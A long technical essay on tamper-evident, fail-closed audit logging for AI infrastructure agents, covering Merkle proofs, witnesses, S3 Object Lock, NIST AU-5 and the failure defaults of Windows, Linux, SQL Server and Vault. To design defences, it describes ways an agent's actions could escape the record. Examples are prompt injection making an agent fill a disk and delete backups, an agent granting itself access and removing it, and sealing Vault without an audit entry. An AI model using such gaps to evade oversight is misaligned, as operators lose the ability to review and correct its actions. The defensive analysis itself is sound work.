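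The logging service journald, which many Linux distributions install by default, can provide forward security by sealing its log with a key that changes at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes. An intruder can still rewrite anything in the current interval. Dörre and Ottenhues found that older intervals weren't safe either, because one flaw let an attacker forge arbitrary past entries and another let truncation go undetected. Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, an entry in a public list of security flaws, describes the truncation problem and adds that the developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability.

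### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain requires working through all the records after it, which is impractical in a log of 80 million. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of that size might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, compared with about 3 KB with their own design.

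It uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. For eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         f1234                f5678
        /     \              /     \
      f12     f34          f56     f78
      / \     / \          / \     / \
    f1   f2 f3   f4      f5   f6 f7   f8
```

The bottom row holds the fingerprints of the eight records. Above it, f12 is the fingerprint of f1 and f2 joined, f1234 is the fingerprint of f12 and f34 joined, and so on up to the root. A change to any record therefore changes the root.

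Suppose a customer knows the root and wants to check that record 2, the deletion of volume 7, is in the log. The retailer sends record 2 with three fingerprints: f1, f34 and f5678. The customer hashes record 2 to get f2, combines it with f1 to get f12, combines that with f34 to get f1234, and combines that with f5678. If the result equals the root, record 2 is in the log exactly as shown. This is called an inclusion proof. The customer never sees the other seven records, which may contain other people's data.

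Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had six records. That root was the fingerprint of f1234 and f56. The log now has eight records, and the retailer sends f1234, f56 and f78. The customer recalculates the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six records are the same in both versions. If someone had since edited record 2, f1234 would be different, and no set of fingerprints could produce both roots. A retailer that had cut its log back to four records couldn't produce the proof either, so truncation is now detectable. For a million records, a consistency proof contains at most 21 fingerprints.

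The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Its first version, RFC 6962, appeared in 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) replaced it with a revised design and gives exact procedures for both proofs. The design also puts one marker byte in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of fingerprints before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of fingerprints as a record.

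Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that it can prove a search result is complete. The retailer could flag each deletion when it logs it, and each point in the tree would carry a flag if anything beneath it did. An auditor who asks for all deletions would then get them with proof that the retailer left out no flagged record. The same method lets a log's keeper remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. Both proofs cover only entries that were logged and flagged correctly.

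### Why somebody else must hold the checkpoint

In the examples above, the customer already had the root. If only the retailer has it, the retailer can edit record 2, rebuild the tree and announce a new root. Signing the root doesn't help, because the retailer can sign the new one too. The manual for bernstein, for instance, describes a command that stores a Merkle root in a folder inside the log's own directory. The stored root can expose a damaged or missing file, but an intruder with the key could rebuild the chain and replace the root.

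A checkpoint therefore helps expose alteration by the log's keeper only if another party has a copy. An August 2026 draft at the IETF calls this party a witness. The witness receives checkpoints, verifies that each is consistent with the earlier ones, and keeps or countersigns them. It could be an auditor, an insurer or a customer, and it needs very little storage. It learns nothing about the records, because the root in each checkpoint is only a fingerprint.

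Somebody must carry out the checks. Crosby and Wallach argue that if a log's keeper knows nobody will ever audit a checkpoint, it can tamper with the records under it, and the log is no longer tamper-evident. The keeper could also show different witnesses different histories. For example, the retailer might give its auditor a log that blames the agent and its insurer one that blames the engineer. Each version would pass every test on its own, and the fraud would be exposed only if the auditor and the insurer compared roots. Crosby and Wallach want the parties to exchange checkpoints for this reason. Laurie and colleagues leave the problem outside their standard and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

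Records written since the last checkpoint have no protection from the log's keeper. If the retailer sends a checkpoint every hour on the hour, the record from 02:14 can be changed until 03:00. If someone falsifies it at 02:40, the next checkpoint will confirm the false version. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as a setting that the designer chooses based on how often they expect a break-in.

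Agents work in bursts, so scheduling checkpoints by time alone works poorly. An agent that makes 50 calls a second could add 180,000 unprotected records in an hour. It makes more sense to send a checkpoint after a fixed number of records or a fixed time, whichever comes first, and an extra one just before any irreversible action. For volume 7, the harness would log the planned deletion, send the root to the witness, and only then issue the command.

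The retailer could also send complete records to the other party. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that were often offline, but a harness that manages cloud servers usually has a working connection. A full copy can be used to restore what someone changed, while a checkpoint only reveals that something changed. After a break in the chain, operators following bernstein's manual compare the damaged lines with a copy in an outside monitoring system to find which fields someone edited. Copies can also lag. The manual's sample configuration sends records in batches of 100 with a 30-second interval, so the outside system may lack the most recent ones.

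### Write-once storage

Cloud providers offer storage that blocks deletion. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a write-once-read-many feature of S3, the company's file storage service. The customer sets a retention period for a file, and S3 rejects requests to overwrite or permanently delete that version of the file until the period ends.

The feature has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock. The AWS web console applies this override by default, so a user with that permission can delete a locked file there without any extra step. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock period, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole AWS account, so a retailer using this mode should keep its logs in a separate account where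 the agent has no permissions.

S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of a file, so anyone with ordinary write access can still hide a locked log by uploading a new version under the same name. A simple delete request also hides the log and returns a success message, although S3 only adds a delete marker. Someone who opens the log by name could then get a forged version or no file, even though the original is still stored. To find the original, an investigator has to list all versions and read the oldest one.

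Object Lock prevents deletion, which a hash chain can't do, but it relies on permissions that AWS enforces. An outsider with a copy of the log can't tell from the copy whether AWS ever locked the original, or whether someone edited the file before uploading it. With a checkpoint, the outsider can test the copy without trusting AWS or the retailer. The retailer would do well to use both, locking the files to preserve the records and storing checkpoints with a witness to show that the records are the original ones.

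Compliance mode also stops the retailer from replacing an entry with a tombstone when someone has a right to erasure. The retailer can instead encrypt sensitive content before storing it and destroy the key on request, but whether that satisfies data protection law depends on the jurisdiction.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a prototype for AI agents. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the policy verdict, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had read, the versions of the agent's code, and any other agent that delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

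The records form a hash chain. After every 100 records, the prototype builds a Merkle tree over the batch and hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result, much as CloudTrail links its digest files. It then publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain, which serves as the witness.

The researchers tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the change.

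| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All of these and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 10% that the hash chain misses is the final record, which has no later record to expose a change. The bottom row confirms that a log can't reveal by itself that a second history exists, since both versions are internally valid.

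The 100% result for the Merkle tree without published roots overstates the protection it offers. The simulated attacker changed a record but left the stored tree alone, whereas a real intruder on the same machine could rebuild the tree. The log's length also helped, because its 10,000 records divided evenly into batches of 100, which put the final record in a completed batch. If the log had stopped at 10,050 records, the last 50 would have had no tree yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a break-in requires a copy held elsewhere.

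The full system adds very little time and storage per event. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. The paper's summary presents the 48 microseconds as added time, but the difference is about 27, which is negligible next to a cloud command that crosses the internet. Completing a batch took around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. These figures come from one machine and mostly artificial events, although a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent gave a similar pattern.

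Publishing checkpoints also costs money, and shorter intervals cost more. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 1,000 events leaves up to 17 minutes of records open to revision and costs about $0.23 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network. A checkpoint every 10 events cuts this to 10 seconds and costs about $23. On the main Ethereum network, the same two options would cost $689 and $68,850. These dollar amounts are rough because they combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed fees.

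The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is worthwhile when organisations in a dispute hadn't agreed on a neutral party beforehand. The researchers didn't test these alternatives against their own system.

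The paper also describes completeness as "an explicit non-goal". The chain, the trees and the published roots will verify even if the agent bypassed the recorder or someone suppressed a record before it entered the chain. If the blockchain is unreachable, the agent's actions still go ahead, and unprotected records accumulate until the connection returns.

### An account that its keeper can't quietly revise

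These tools make the retailer commit to its account early. If the harness records the deletion at 02:14 and a witness has the checkpoint a minute later, the account is fixed before anyone knows the order database is gone. By the next morning, the engineer, the storage team and the agent's supplier may each prefer a different version, but the retailer can no longer put the engineer's name in record 2 and present the result as the original. It can still withhold the log or say it was lost, but everyone will see that it has done so.

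An unaltered entry may still be wrong. If the harness wrongly named the engineer from the start, the witness's checkpoint includes that error, and every later check will confirm that nobody has changed it. To find the mistake, an investigator would need a record from a second writer, such as the control plane. The retailer can't correct the entry quietly. It has to add a new one describing the error, and anyone who reads the log will find both.

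## The case for stopping changes when the record cannot be guaranteed

An append-only log protects a record only after the harness has written it. While the log store is down, the harness must either fail open and delete volume 7 without a record, or fail closed and leave the volume alone. The case for failing closed depends on how much harm an unrecorded change does compared with a late one.

### What an unrecorded change costs

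Nobody can fully attribute or review a change that left no record, or reliably reverse it. If an agent deleted a storage volume without leaving a record, the cloud provider's log would still show which role deleted it, but not the instruction, the approval or the volume's earlier state. Reversal suffers most, because someone undoing a change to a firewall rule needs the old rule. Teams that keep their intended configuration in files can often restore it from there, so a missing record hinders reversal less for routine settings than for data and permissions.

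After a 40-minute logging outage, the retailer also can't tell from its own log whether the agent made no changes during that time or 4,000. If one of them created an administrator account, that account still works after logging resumes. The investigation therefore has to cover every resource the agent's credentials could reach. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) compared two kinds of credential in a simulated cloud. Ordinary standing credentials could change 450 resources on average, while a credential issued for one approved action could change only one. Narrow credentials leave less to investigate, and so does an intact log at the provider.

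Finally, if a system allows changes while logging is down, anyone who can disrupt the log can act without being recorded. An attacker who has tricked the agent with planted text could have it flood the log until the disk is full and then delete the backups. Under a fail-closed rule, the agent would stop when the disk filled, and the backups would survive. With a log that works 99.95% of the time and 2,000 changes a year spread evenly, the retailer should expect about one unrecorded change a year. That average is a poor guide to the risk of an attack, because an attacker would choose which change goes unrecorded.

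These claims support waiting whenever an unrecorded change would do more harm than the delay. An agent deleting a volume to save on storage can easily wait, since one more night barely affects the bill. The decision is harder when the agent is adding servers during a sale, because the delay could also do harm. The rule only covers changes that pass through the check, so an agent with a shell and a developer's credentials could bypass it.

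### What NIST and a US defence guide require

The basic NIST control on logging failures, AU-5, is reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-05 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*. It requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a chosen time when logging fails, and to take any additional actions the organisation has specified. The examples of such actions range from shutting down the system to overwriting the oldest records or no longer generating any. An organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert. The retailer could therefore comply with AU-5 while its agent deleted volumes with logging off, provided that the chosen people were alerted in time.

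An extension, AU-5(4), is stricter. For the logging failures that an organisation specifies, it requires one of three responses:

- a full system shutdown
- a partial system shutdown
- a degraded mode in which only limited functions remain available

The requirement does not apply if an alternate audit logging capability exists. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that this extension is in none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of different importance, so an organisation that follows a baseline can leave it out. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* also says that a complete shutdown may be unwarranted for reasons of business continuity.

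For infrastructure agents, the degraded mode fits best. The agent can still inspect volumes and draft proposals, but it can't change anything.

The exception for an alternate log could let the retailer avoid ever stopping changes. Guidance in Open Security Architecture's *AU-15 Alternate Audit Logging Capability* allows the alternate to be a short-term measure and to provide only part of what the main log does. The cloud provider's log arguably qualifies, and it is nearly always running. A sensible policy would accept an alternate only if it can store the exact command, the approval and the earlier state.

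The now-archived US defence requirement *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* allows an exception only when "availability is an overriding concern". In that case, a system whose log storage is full must keep recording and overwrite the oldest records first. A system that loses contact with a central log server must queue records locally and synchronise them later. The local queue suits agents much better, because overwriting lets anyone who can generate enough entries erase the evidence of their earlier actions.

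The defence rule applies to an operating system, so following it stops every program on the machine. The retailer can apply the same principle with less disruption by stopping only the agent's changes and keeping the shop running.

### Recording the intention before acting

To apply such a rule, the harness needs a test for whether the record is safe. It can get one from the two entries described earlier, one before the command and one after it, provided that it waits for the first:

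1. It writes the first entry, the intent record, and waits until storage confirms that the entry is durable.
2. It sends the command to the control plane.
3. It writes the second entry, the outcome record, with the control plane's response.

The wait in step 1 is essential because the operating system may keep a file write in memory for a while before putting it on disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that if a system acknowledges a decision before any durable write, an immediate crash can erase the evidence after the caller has relied on it. Putting the write in a background queue carries the same risk. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable, and a harness could refuse to delete anything if the receipt is marked "not durable".

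Ideally, recording a change and making it would be one atomic step, so that either both happen or neither does. A database can do this for its own changes. But the retailer runs the log and the cloud provider runs the volume, and an ordinary deletion command gives the two systems no way to commit together. Messages between them can also get lost. Shaw points out, for a policy decision point and its client, that no protocol over an unreliable channel can commit the record and inform the client in a single step. The designer can only choose which kind of error a crash leaves behind.

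The table shows what the retailer finds if the harness crashes at each point.

| Moment of the crash | Entries in the log | Volume 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | None, or an incomplete last entry | Still there |
| After the intent record, before the command | Intent only | Still there |
| After the command, before the response | Intent only | Deleted, or still there |
| After the response, before the outcome record is durable | Intent only | Deleted |
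| After the outcome record is durable | Intent and outcome | Deleted |

The log looks the same after any of the three middle crashes, so the retailer has to check the volume. If the harness had acted before recording, the log might contain nothing to prompt that check.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied a system that uses reconciliation after a crash. The system looks for evidence at the target, classifies each unfinished action as having taken effect, not having taken effect, or unknown, and leaves the unknown ones unresolved. With reconciliation switched off, the system never repeated an action, but all 100 crashes between an effect and its completion record stayed ambiguous.

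To reconcile the deletion of volume 7, the retailer would look for the matching request in the provider's log and check whether the volume is still in its inventory. A missing volume doesn't prove that the command ran, because somebody else may have deleted it. If the volume is still there, the command may still be on its way, so the harness has to wait for the longest plausible delay before concluding that nothing happened.

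Retrying without checking is risky too. If the interrupted command created a server, a second attempt could create another. An idempotency key prevents this only if the receiver supports it. The key is an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) builds the order into a proxy between agents and their tools. The proxy holds each call that would have an effect until the proposal and the decision on it are durable. It then writes a durable entry that the release is starting before it passes the call on. After a crash, Janus resumes from its log and may send the same call again. It records an idempotency key, but the proxy doesn't forward the key to the tool, so a tool that crashed midway may receive the call twice. Janus can also work through a client library, which is weaker because the client runs the action itself and could ignore a refusal.

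Single-use approvals need the same treatment. Shaw cites an individual IETF draft that requires the system to durably record an approval as used before releasing permission. If the harness crashes just after recording it, the engineer has to give another approval, but this is a small nuisance compared with one approval authorising two deletions.

### A pipeline that assembles its evidence after acting

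He and Yu call missing evidence "an authorization failure", where most designs would treat it as a monitoring problem. In their design, an agent can't change infrastructure directly. It submits a proposal, and the system compiles a structured file with the proposed change, the relevant context, the policy, the risk and the limits of what it may authorise. Several independent evaluators vote on that file. If enough approve, a broker issues a temporary credential that covers only the approved action.

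The published algorithm doesn't fully follow the principle. It builds the file, collects the votes, decides, issues the credential, and executes the change before it assembles the evidence chain. If the evidence store fails just after a volume is deleted, the evidence isn't saved, and no earlier step would have prevented the deletion. He and Yu say that execution is incomplete until the evidence is durable, but that rule doesn't restore the deleted data.

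The formal argument has a similar gap. It derives completeness from the assumption that nobody can silently modify or delete a record after the system has appended it. That assumption is about integrity and doesn't imply that the append succeeded.

The prototype may do better than the algorithm. It writes each record in about four parts: the file, the votes, the issue or refusal of the credential, and the outcome. If the broker waits until the first three parts are durable before it runs the command, those parts amount to an intent record, but the paper doesn't say whether the broker waits.

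The evaluation can't settle the question because He and Yu report no test in which the evidence store itself failed. With the store working, the prototype produced complete evidence for all 10,000 simulated attempts, including 2,400 unsafe ones with problems such as stale data, malformed votes and attempts to reuse a credential for something else. He and Yu also deliberately lost some receipts from external systems.

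The repair is small. The system would append everything it knows before execution, wait for confirmation, run the command, and append the outcome.

### Emergencies, full disks and an extra dependency

The most serious objection is that a halt can block the repair that would end it. Suppose a bad network rule cuts the harness off from its log store. The agent could fix the rule, but it can't record the fix while the rule is in place. Somebody must be able to act without the normal record, and the retailer should give that power to a person rather than the agent. This delays the repair, since an agent might have fixed the rule in seconds, while an engineer has to wake up and log in first.

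If changes stop whenever the log is unavailable, an attacker can block the agent's changes by filling a disk. Under a fail-open rule, however, the same full disk would let the attacker make changes without a record, which is usually worse. Stopping the agent's changes also does not affect the data plane, so customers can still place orders. The danger is greater if the shop depends on the agent to replace failed servers, because an attacker could fill the log and wait for a server to fail. A script is a better choice for that job, since its steps are known in advance.

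The retailer can also make the disk less likely to fill up. NIST's extension AU-5(1) requires a warning when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity. AU-5(3) requires limits on network traffic based on log capacity, and the system must reject or delay traffic above them. An equivalent for agents would cap how fast each one can write to the log and reserve some space for outcome records and emergency work.

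The extra dependency is easier to quantify. Suppose the control plane is available 99.9% of the time and the log 99.95%, and their failures are independent. The agent can make changes only when both work:

`0.999 × 0.9995 = 0.9985`

The control plane alone is unavailable for 8.8 hours a year. Stopping changes whenever the log is down raises the total time without changes to 13.1 hours, an increase of about 4.4 hours. With a second log, the agent needs to stop only when both logs are down. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.0005 × 0.0005 of the year, or about eight seconds.

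| Arrangement | Extra time without agent changes, per year |
|---|---|
| One log | 4.4 hours |
| Two logs, either is enough, independent failures | 8 seconds |
| Two logs, either is enough, 5% of each log's downtime shared | 13 minutes |
| Two logs, both must confirm | 8.7 hours |

The ideal downtime of eight seconds assumes that the two logs fail independently. Logs in the same data centre, or behind the same login service, will often fail together, and even a 5% overlap in their outages makes the downtime about a hundred times longer. The last row shows what happens when a retailer requires two copies of every record before each change. It gets better protection against loss, but twice the downtime of a single log.

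The yearly totals also don't show how outages are distributed. Spread evenly, 4.4 hours is about five minutes a week, which would hardly affect a storage cleanup. A single 4.4-hour outage on the busiest shopping day would be much worse. Frequent short halts are also risky, because engineers who are tired of them may give the agent a shell and their own credentials, allowing its changes to bypass both the rule and the log.

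Waiting for the log record to reach durable storage also slows each change, typically by milliseconds. That delay matters little for a deletion but could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small changes.

### The case for failing open

Some designers deliberately let an action proceed when its record fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs whose capture never blocks the agent. If the disk is full, the agent's call goes ahead, and the recorder notes the lost record and adds it to a count. An opt-in strict mode refuses overlapping recordings, which is a much narrower safeguard than refusing every action whose record fails.

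This is reasonable because NovaFabric hooks into many client libraries, and a fault in any hook could break the agent. For example, one hook used to read a whole web response to measure its size, so a streamed reply reached the agent only after the stream had ended. If the recorder also failed closed, an object that it couldn't convert to text would stop the work. A researcher running a long job on a computing cluster shouldn't lose it because one log entry couldn't be saved.

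According to Shaw, *Enforcement Points for Agents*, an individual IETF draft by Liu and Ni from November 2026, similarly recommends that components that only observe generally fail open. Another draft, IETF's *EP Enforcement Point* (2026), requires the component that enforces decisions to fail closed when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible as long as no component both observes and enforces.

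The conflict arises when an observer holds the only copy of something important. In the retailer's system, only the harness stores the agent's full prompt and stated reason. If the retailer used a fail-open recorder for these, it would in effect be allowing the agent to delete volumes without a record of them, perhaps without anyone realizing they had made that decision.

A count of lost records at least reveals that something is missing. Shaw mentions a company whose language model gateway lets requests through when logging fails, and whose first background queue for audit records silently lost data in production. But a count can fail too. NovaFabric, for example, keeps it in a file with the rest of the run's records, so a full disk could plausibly prevent that write as well.

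Failing open, which means letting a change proceed when its record can't be guaranteed, is reasonable if a missing record would do little harm or another log already holds the necessary details. But an agent deleting a database to save money gains almost nothing by going ahead without that guarantee.

### Which actions should stop

A workable halt starts with a list of actions, agreed before anything fails. Arslan's classification is a useful basis for this list. It separates steps with no effect, reversible steps, steps that need a compensating action such as a refund, and irreversible steps, which it divides by whether the system can hold them until approval.

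A reversible change can still do lasting harm, though. An agent could grant itself access to the customer database, copy it, and remove the permission a minute later. Restoring the settings would not undo the copying. Changes to permissions and to logging itself should therefore stop, along with deletions, when the record can't be guaranteed.

| Action | While the main log is unavailable |
|---|---|
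| List volumes, read settings, draft a plan | Continues |
| Resize a test server or add capacity within a fixed limit | Continues if a second log confirms a durable intent record |
| Delete data, backups or a production server | Stops |
| Change permissions, credentials or logging settings | Stops |

Letting reads continue is a compromise, since the agent could read something confidential during the outage. Similarly, He and Yu advise against imposing the full overhead of their system on routine reads and low-risk operations. A retailer with very sensitive data might want to stop some reads too.

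Halting changes requires revoking the agent's credentials as well as stopping its harness, or the agent could continue through another route. Short-lived credentials help because they soon expire even if nobody revokes them. In He and Yu's prototype, a credential for a destructive action typically lasts 300 seconds.

### Changes already in progress

When the log fails, some commands will be waiting, some will be on their way to the control plane, and some will have finished without an outcome record. The harness should hold the waiting commands. It should let commands it has already sent finish, because killing the harness midway only creates another unknown outcome. It should then keep their responses on local disk until the log returns.

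That may still leave work for later. Xu's full system did not mark an action as finished without its evidence, and deliberate failures in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. A system that does not guess at outcomes will leave such cases open, and the retailer should plan for people to work through them.

Changes with several steps are harder to stop safely. Suppose the agent is moving the order database to a new volume and has detached the old one when the log fails. Stopping at once would prevent unlogged changes but leave the shop without a database. The intent record for the whole move should therefore list the safe stopping points and the steps that lead back to each. If the log fails, the harness may then finish or undo the current stage, recording each step locally, but must stop at the next safe point. Similarly, Janus accepts a step with effects only if the step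 has a compensating action or a gate that can hold it.

### Emergency access and gap markers

A person who must act during the halt should leave a gap marker, an entry showing that an action ran without its normal record. In the system Shaw studied, the client library writes these markers for agents whose role allows them to fail open. It flushes the marker to local disk before the action proceeds and delivers it to the central log later. The retailer could do the same for its engineers' emergency work. A useful marker would contain the person's name, the exact command, the reason, the time, the failure that prevented normal logging, and an identifier that also appears in the provider's log.

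The identifier prevents double counting. Shaw found cases where the client gave up waiting and wrote a gap marker, but the decision point still recorded the same call normally. Both entries were true, but adding up recorded and unrecorded actions separately would count that call twice.

He and Yu also allow emergency access. The rules on who must approve it may change, but the file, the narrow credential, the evidence and a later review remain mandatory. Their emergency credentials typically last 120 seconds. This is a good model for most emergencies, but it can't help if the evidence store itself needs repair. In that case the retailer needs the local marker, or a colleague taking notes on paper if the local disk has failed too.

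The agent must not be able to use the emergency route. Otherwise anyone who can plant text in its context could tell it there is an emergency.

### Conditions for resuming

A log server that answers again isn't sufficient reason to restart the agent, because it may have lost records or come back from an old copy. Before changes resume, the retailer should confirm the following:

1. The log is internally sound. Beshane's prototype stops completely after a failed write, so that it can't skip a number and carry on. When it restarts, it makes sure that no other process is writing, removes only an incomplete last record, rejects any damaged complete record, and requires unbroken numbering from the start.
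2. The log still contains everything up to the last checkpoint that a witness holds. Beshane's checks can't detect a return to an older valid copy, so this needs outside evidence.
3. A test record reaches durable storage, the harness can read it back, and the disk has room to spare.
4. The harness has reconciled every intent record that lacks an outcome. If one remains unknown, the resource it concerns stays locked while work on others resumes.
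5. The queued records and gap markers are in the main log, and somebody has compared them with the provider's log for the same period. A change that appears only in the provider's log is a possible security incident, and the agent stays off until someone explains it.
6. Commands that waited through the outage have expired. The agent must read the current state again and get new approval where the rules require it. In Shaw's tests, some requests that had waited for a failed database received a decision seconds later, after the client's deadline had passed.

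Software can check most of this, and it could reasonably restart the agent by itself after a five-minute outage with no unknown outcomes. If records are missing or a change has no explanation, a person other than the engineer whose task is waiting should decide whether to restart the agent.

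## What deployed systems do when logging fails

Most infrastructure software that keeps an audit log lets its operator choose between failing open and failing closed, much as NIST's AU-5 does. Nearly all of this software fails open by default.

The retailer's agent could depend on several such systems. Its harness runs on Windows or Linux, and the agent may change a SQL Server database, fetch keys from Vault (HashiCorp's store for passwords and keys), or reconfigure Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rules engine, could serve as the policy decision point. CloudTrail logs calls to AWS's control plane.

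| System | Who writes the record | Does the action wait for it? | If the record can't be written | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows security log | Windows | Not stated | The machine stops, if the setting is on | Setting off |
| Linux audit, in memory | Kernel | No, the record follows the action | Silence, a warning or a crash on purpose | Warning |
| Linux audit, on disk | auditd | No, with default settings | Anything from a warning to a shutdown | Logging suspended |
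| SQL Server | The database | Only with a queue delay of zero | Continue, fail the operation or shut down | Continue; new audits start switched off |
| Vault | Vault | Yes | Vault refuses the request | No auditing on a new cluster |
| Kubernetes, log file | API server | The response does | The request fails only in strict mode | Nothing logged without a policy file |
| Kubernetes, remote log | API server | No, with default settings | Events lost once the buffer overflows | As above |
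| OPA decision log | OPA | No | Retries, then lost events if a limit applies | Needs configuration |
| CloudTrail | AWS | No | The call goes ahead; its entry is late or missing | Management events on, data events off |

These are documented behaviours and factory settings. A test can contradict the documentation, as one Vault user found, and many operators change the settings.

### Windows and Linux

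Windows has a setting that stops the machine when it can't write to the security log. Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for this setting, explains that two security certification schemes, TCSEC C2 and Common Criteria, required systems to prevent events they could not log. The setting is off by default on every type of server Microsoft lists.

Windows can be set to stop the machine when it can't write to the audit log. It usually stops because the log is full and the retention rule forbids overwriting. If the rule allows overwriting, Windows replaces the oldest entries and keeps running, so the stop setting doesn't protect against someone who floods the log to push out earlier evidence.

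Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker can force a shutdown by generating enough security events, and that the shutdown is abrupt. The file system survives, but Microsoft can't guarantee that every application's data files will. If the order database ran on that server, shutting down to preserve the record of a deletion could damage the data itself. After the shutdown, someone has to sign in, clear the log and reset the option.

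On Linux, the kernel produces audit records and a background program called auditd writes them to disk. Each has its own failure setting, so making one stricter does not change the other.

The kernel writes an audit record as a system call ends, after the program has done what the record describes. Records then queue for auditd. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual for the tool that configures auditing, the queue holds 64 records by default, and when it is full the kernel waits up to 60 seconds for room. If there is still no room, the kernel can report nothing, print a warning (the default) or panic, which means crashing deliberately, depending on the failure setting. *audit_set_failure(3)* describes the panic option as a way to prevent use of the machine once it has lost audit events.

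The kernel also counts the records it has lost, but a privileged user can reset that count to zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the log is complete.

For auditd, the most likely failure is a full disk. *auditd.conf(5)* (Grubb, 2025) lists the possible responses, which include issuing a warning, deleting the oldest logs, running a custom script, switching the machine to single-user mode, and shutting it down. The riskiest option may be "suspend", in which auditd stops writing logs but keeps running, so a monitoring system that checks only whether auditd is running will miss the failure.

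Grubb's manual does not give the default response to a full disk, but OpenDev's notes for a script that hardens Linux servers list it as "suspend". The script changes this to a warning, which an administrator will see if the machine forwards its system messages elsewhere. A stricter checklist for Red Hat Linux, which Tenable reproduces, calls for single-user mode or a shutdown. Three Linux servers could respond to a full disk in three different ways, so an investigator would have to read the configuration file on the retailer's machine to know which applied.

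For sites with strict requirements, Grubb recommends responding in stages as the disk fills. The system sends an email when space runs low, drops to single-user mode when space is nearly gone, and ends all access when the disk is full. Single-user mode should begin while there is still enough space to log the administrator's repairs. An earlier version allowed a shutdown at the first warning, but the developers deprecated that option because it kept administrators from fixing the problem.

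A perfect Linux log could show that the harness started the cloud provider's command-line tool at 02:14, but it still wouldn't show whether the provider then deleted volume 7.

### SQL Server

Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* lists three options an operator can choose for when SQL Server can't write an audit record: CONTINUE, SHUTDOWN and FAIL_OPERATION. Under CONTINUE, the default, the database keeps running but doesn't retain the records, which Microsoft warns can allow unaudited activity. SHUTDOWN stops the whole server. FAIL_OPERATION rejects only the actions that would have needed a record.

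FAIL_OPERATION is close to the selective halt that suits infrastructure agents. If the retailer audits deletions and permission changes but not ordinary orders, the agent can't drop a table when the log disk is full, but customers can still place orders.

However, a separate SQL Server setting lets audit records wait in a queue, by default for up to one second, before the server forces them to be processed. An action could finish before its record is safe, and a crash during that second could destroy the record. The delay can be set as high as almost 25 days, or to zero, which makes delivery synchronous.

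SQL Server can also limit the number of audit files. With MAX_ROLLOVER_FILES, it deletes the oldest file when it needs a new one. If MAX_FILES is set instead, it keeps every file, and once it reaches the limit, any further audited action fails with an error. Microsoft doesn't explain how MAX_FILES interacts with CONTINUE, which is supposed to let actions proceed when logging fails, so operators who rely on either setting should test the two together.

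SQL Server creates every audit disabled, and a separate command turns it on. A retailer that asks an agent to "set up auditing with FAIL_OPERATION" could get a definition that looks correct but doesn't record or block anything.

### Vault

Vault can also issue temporary credentials, so an agent may need Vault to reach the cloud. Vault writes its audit log to one or more destinations, called audit devices, such as a file, the system log service or a network connection. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* says Vault guarantees that at least one enabled device will save each entry. If no device can save the entry, Vault refuses the request.

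This gives the retailer a fail-closed rule without any change to the harness, as long as auditing is turned on. If each run needs a fresh credential from Vault, no new run can start while Vault's log is down. A run that already has its credential is unaffected, because the agent's requests to the cloud don't go through Vault. Vault doesn't check the harness's own log, which could fail while Vault's still works.

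HashiCorp Vault's audit log excludes requests to initialise Vault, replace its master keys, and seal or unseal it. Sealing locks Vault so that nobody can get secrets out. An agent with permission to seal Vault could therefore cut off every system that depends on it without leaving an entry in the audit log.

The price of refusing is downtime, and the causes can be trivial. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes three:

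- The disk that holds the audit file fills up.
- The program listening at the other end of a network connection stops.
- Someone lists a very large number of certificates, and the resulting entry is too long for the system log.

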